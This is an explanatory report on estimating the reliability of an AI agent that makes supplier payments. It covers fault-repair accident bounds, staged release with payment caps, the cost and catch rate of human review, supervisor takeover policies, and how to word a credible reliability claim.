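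*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends a partial solution, which is to pair the machine-learning system with a conventional safety system that engineers can verify separately. The payments firm can do this by having ordinary code enforce payment limits. It can then defend a high P for the code without making the same claim about the AI.

### Outside safeguards and fixing faults

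In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (2013), Peter Bishop argues that critical software may not need an extremely low failure rate. Bishop calculates that if aircraft software were only as reliable as testing can show, there would be about 500,000 fatal airliner accidents a year worldwide. The actual number was about 40, from all causes.

Part of Bishop's explanation is that aircraft have backup systems and pilots who can step in, so most software failures don't cause accidents. The other part is that engineers fix faults once they find them. Together these give a limit on the average number of accidents over the software's whole life:

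accidents ≤ dangerous faults × chance that a failure gets past the safeguards ÷ chance of fixing the fault after each failure

In the paper's example, an aircraft system has one dangerous fault, one failure in 1,000 causes an accident, and engineers have a 10% chance of fixing the fault each time it appears. On average, the fault causes 10 failures and 0.01 accidents before engineers fix it. The failure rate doesn't change these averages, because it affects how soon failures occur but not how many occur before a repair succeeds. The averages assume that all the aircraft are grounded during repairs. If they keep flying for the three months a repair takes, the average number of accidents roughly doubles.

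The same calculation looks encouraging for the payments firm. Suppose its AI has five dangerous faults, reviewers miss one bad payment in ten, and each repair has a 50% chance of working:

5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 1 catastrophe over the system's life

However, each assumption is weaker for AI. The firm can stop payments within seconds of noticing a problem, but a well-forged invoice may go unnoticed for weeks. The number of faults is also a guess. If 1,000 unusual invoice layouts each mislead the AI in a different way, the same formula gives up to 200 catastrophes.

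How well a repair works depends on where the firm makes it. If the AI reads yen as dollars, the firm can use ordinary code to take the currency from the purchase order, which removes that mistake for any invoice whose purchase order is correct. Adding a sentence to the AI's instructions may only make the mistake rarer. To show that the AI now misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000 yen invoices, the firm would need to test it on 3,000 varied yen invoices without a single misreading.

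Bishop also assumes that repairs create no new faults. If each attempt creates b new dangerous faults on average, the formula becomes:

accidents ≤ dangerous faults × chance of getting past the safeguards ÷ (chance of fixing − b)

With b at 0.4, the payments firm's figure rises from one catastrophe to five. With b at 0.5 or more, the figure has no limit, because repairs create faults at least as fast as they remove them. Published measurements of b for AI agents are hard to find. Adding one line of instructions to Anthropic's Claude Code lowered its performance on a test, which shows that b is not zero for small changes to such systems.

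Bishop acknowledges that early users may face more risk than the lifetime average suggests, and that regulators did not accept this kind of argument. The payments firm has a strong case for outside safeguards, since a payment limit works whatever the AI does. It has a good case for relying on repairs only when the repair is in ordinary code.

### A staged release

Many organisations release a new system on a small scale and expand its use if it works well. Bishop and colleagues' 2022 paper made this more precise with a "confidence horizon", which is how much longer a system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed level. Each period without a failure extends the horizon. Suppose the firm is 50% confident beforehand that the program that copies purchase orders has no faults, and it sets a 10% limit on the chance of failure. A year without a failure then gives a horizon of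 about five and a half months. If the firm is only 10% confident beforehand, the horizon is about five weeks. If the firm makes twice as many payments a month, the horizon in months halves.

The firm can't defend any particular belief in fault-freeness for the AI itself, so it should set the AI's exposure cap from the test results alone. Its original tolerance, $1 million every ten years, averages $100,000 a year. If it counts every overpayment above $1,000 as a failure, the largest payment the AI may make alone is:

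cap = $100,000 ÷ upper bound on failures a year

After n clean trials, the upper bound is 3 ÷ n × 200,000 failures a year, so the cap is simply n ÷ 6 dollars. A release plan might look like this:

| Stage | Clean trials needed | Payments the AI makes alone | Payments of $1 million or more | Chance that one AI payment causes a catastrophe within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | None | None | Clerks prepare them | None |
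| 1 | 30,000 (8 weeks) | Up to $5,000 | Clerks prepare them | Up to 1% |
| 2 | 200,000 (1 year) | Up to $33,000 | The AI prepares them and two people check | Up to 7% |
| 3 | 600,000 (3 years) | Up to $100,000 | The AI prepares them and two people check | Up to 3% |
| 4 | 6 million (30 years) | Any amount | The AI makes them alone | Up to 10% |

In stages 1 to 3, the AI prepares payments between the cap and $1 million, and one clerk approves each of them.

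In stage 1, a single AI payment can cause a catastrophe only if the code that enforces the limits is faulty, and the table assumes a 1% chance of that. In stage 2, the AI could propose up to three catastrophic payments a year. If the two checkers have caught all 150 planted errors, they probably miss no more than 1 in 50, so up to 0.06 catastrophic payments a year would get through. That is a chance of up to about 6% a year, and adding the 1% for faulty code brings it to about 7%. Overall confidence in this limit may be only 90%.

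These caps hold only if the trials are independent and the graders catch every error. If related invoices and missed errors cut the effective number of trials from 200,000 to 50,000, the stage 2 cap falls from $33,000 to about $8,000. The firm still needs a daily limit on the AI's total payments.

The AI should move up a stage only when it reaches the number of clean trials set in advance. If only a clean record counts as a pass, checking at several stages doesn't weaken the 95% confidence. Real systems will probably make a few overpayments above $1,000, and the firm should then lower the cap instead of ignoring them. With one such overpayment in 200,000 trials, the upper bound rises from 3 to 4.7 failures a year, and the cap falls from $33,000 to $21,000.

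The firm should pause the AI after any catastrophic payment, even if the software or a reviewer stopped it, because the safeguard may miss the next one. It should also pause after a cluster of smaller failures. If the AI made three overpayments above $1,000 a year, two would fall in the same week only about once in 600 weeks, so a pair probably means something has changed.

After a repair, the new version needs its own count of clean trials. Salako and Muhammad, following earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, recommend the more cautious approach of keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing. In their example with a uniform prior, one failure raises the total number of trials needed from 4,602 to 9,229. Starting again would always take fewer. The payments firm can calculate the cap both ways and use the lower figure. Suppose the AI fails after 10,000 trials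 and the repaired version then completes 30,000 clean ones. The cap is $5,000 based on the new count alone, but only $4,200 based on the whole record, including the failure.

The firm doesn't have to reach the last stage. Moving from stage 2 to stage 3 requires checking another 400,000 payments, which would cost $800,000 at $2 each. If 5,000 invoices a year fall between $33,000 and $100,000, clerks can approve all of them for $10,000 a year. Giving the AI the largest payments makes even less sense, because there are only about 1,000 a year and keeping them with clerks holds the chance of an AI catastrophe near 1%.

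### What human review is worth

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, break the expected loss from an automated decision into three parts:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average loss

Human review reduces the share of mistakes that cause harm. In one example, a lender's AI handles 1,000 credit applications a month and makes a mistake on 3% of them, and each harmful mistake costs $50,000. With little review, 85% of mistakes cause harm, costing $1.275 million a month. When people check the larger loans, 15% do, costing $225,000. If the review costs $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 better off. All of these figures are assumptions, and a 3% rate of such expensive mistakes makes almost any review worthwhile.

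Rare failures make the decision closer. Review pays for itself when the failure rate is above:

cost of one check ÷ (share of bad payments caught × average loss)

If each check costs the payments firm $2 and each error costs $1 million, review breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 500,000 when reviewers catch every error, and at 1 in 450,000 when they catch 90%. If the true rate is 1 in 200,000, reviewing everything costs $400,000 a year and, with a 90% catch rate, prevents $900,000 in losses on average. If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, review prevents $200,000 in losses on average, and the firm loses money on it.

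A catch rate that low is possible when people trust the system. In the experiment Hatmi cites, about 80% of people followed an AI's wrong recommendation. Srivastava and Sah cite older research that found the same tendency, known as automation bias, in aviation, medicine and process control, but they add no measurements of their own. Neither source tested people who approve payments, so the firm should plant errors and measure how many its own reviewers catch. It should repeat the measurement after months of clean results, when reviewers may have become complacent.

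The firm can also review only payments of $1 million or more, which carry nearly all of the catastrophic risk from single payments. With 1,000 such payments a year, the firm could spend $100 on each, enough for two people to check the bank details separately. The total would be a quarter of the cost of reviewing every payment.

Another option is to adjust the amount of review to the AI's recent record. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's earlier errors help predict later ones, using 163 recorded coding sessions and 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents had to balance goals against rules. In both datasets, taking past errors into account improved predictions of new ones. The coding data are limited, with only 52 errors in the test sessions, but the result supports pausing the AI after a cluster of errors.

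Yan and colleagues then simulated a supervisor who can take over from an AI and hand control back later. A learned switching policy did better than leaving either the AI or the supervisor in charge throughout. The best amount of supervision depended heavily on how strongly errors led to more errors. The supervisor was in control 46% of the time at the normal level of this effect, 0.9% when the researchers halved it, and 74% when they raised it by half. A firm would have to measure the effect in its own system before using such a policy.

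The AI could also decide when to ask for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can avoid irreparable errors by consulting a mentor in unfamiliar situations, and that it asks less often over time. The proof assumes that the agent can tell how similar a new case is to old ones and that similar cases need similar actions. A forged invoice can look almost identical to a real one but need a different action, so the payments firm can't rely on this guarantee to stop fraud.

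The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. If ten numbers describe each case, the agent needs about 4 million times as many cases to halve the proven limit on how far it falls short of the mentor on average.

### What a credible claim says

A vendor might write:

> Our payment agent has processed more than 20 million transactions without a single catastrophic error, making it 99.9999% reliable.

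A buyer can't tell what counts as catastrophic, whether anyone looked for errors, how many versions of the agent contributed, or whether people approved the payments first. The percentage has no stated confidence level and no clear connection to the 20 million transactions. Even if the percentage is right, it allows one failure in a million, which is twice the payments firm's limit.

The payments firm could write this about its own test:

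> From 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2026, version 4.2 of the agent processed all 200,000 of our supplier invoices in a shadow run. We defined a failure and set the length of the test in advance. Graders from outside the project checked every payment and found no overpayment above $1,000. They caught 80 of 100 planted errors. Many invoices came from the same suppliers, so we count the run as 100,000 independent trials. We are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 19,000 payments are overpayments above $1,000. This bound does not show that the agent meets our limit of one $1 million loss in ten years, so our payment software stops it from paying more than $9,500 without approval. The claim does not cover fraud attempts or currencies that were absent from the run. It lapses if the model, its instructions or its tools change.

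A reader can check the arithmetic. Catching 80 of 100 planted errors shows that the graders catch at least 71%, and 3.7 replaces the usual 3 because the firm has split its 5% risk of error between two estimates:

100,000 × 0.71 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 19,000

At a rate of 1 in 19,000, the agent would make at most about 10.5 such overpayments a year. With each capped at $9,500, they would cost no more than about $100,000 a year on average, the amount the firm decided it could tolerate.
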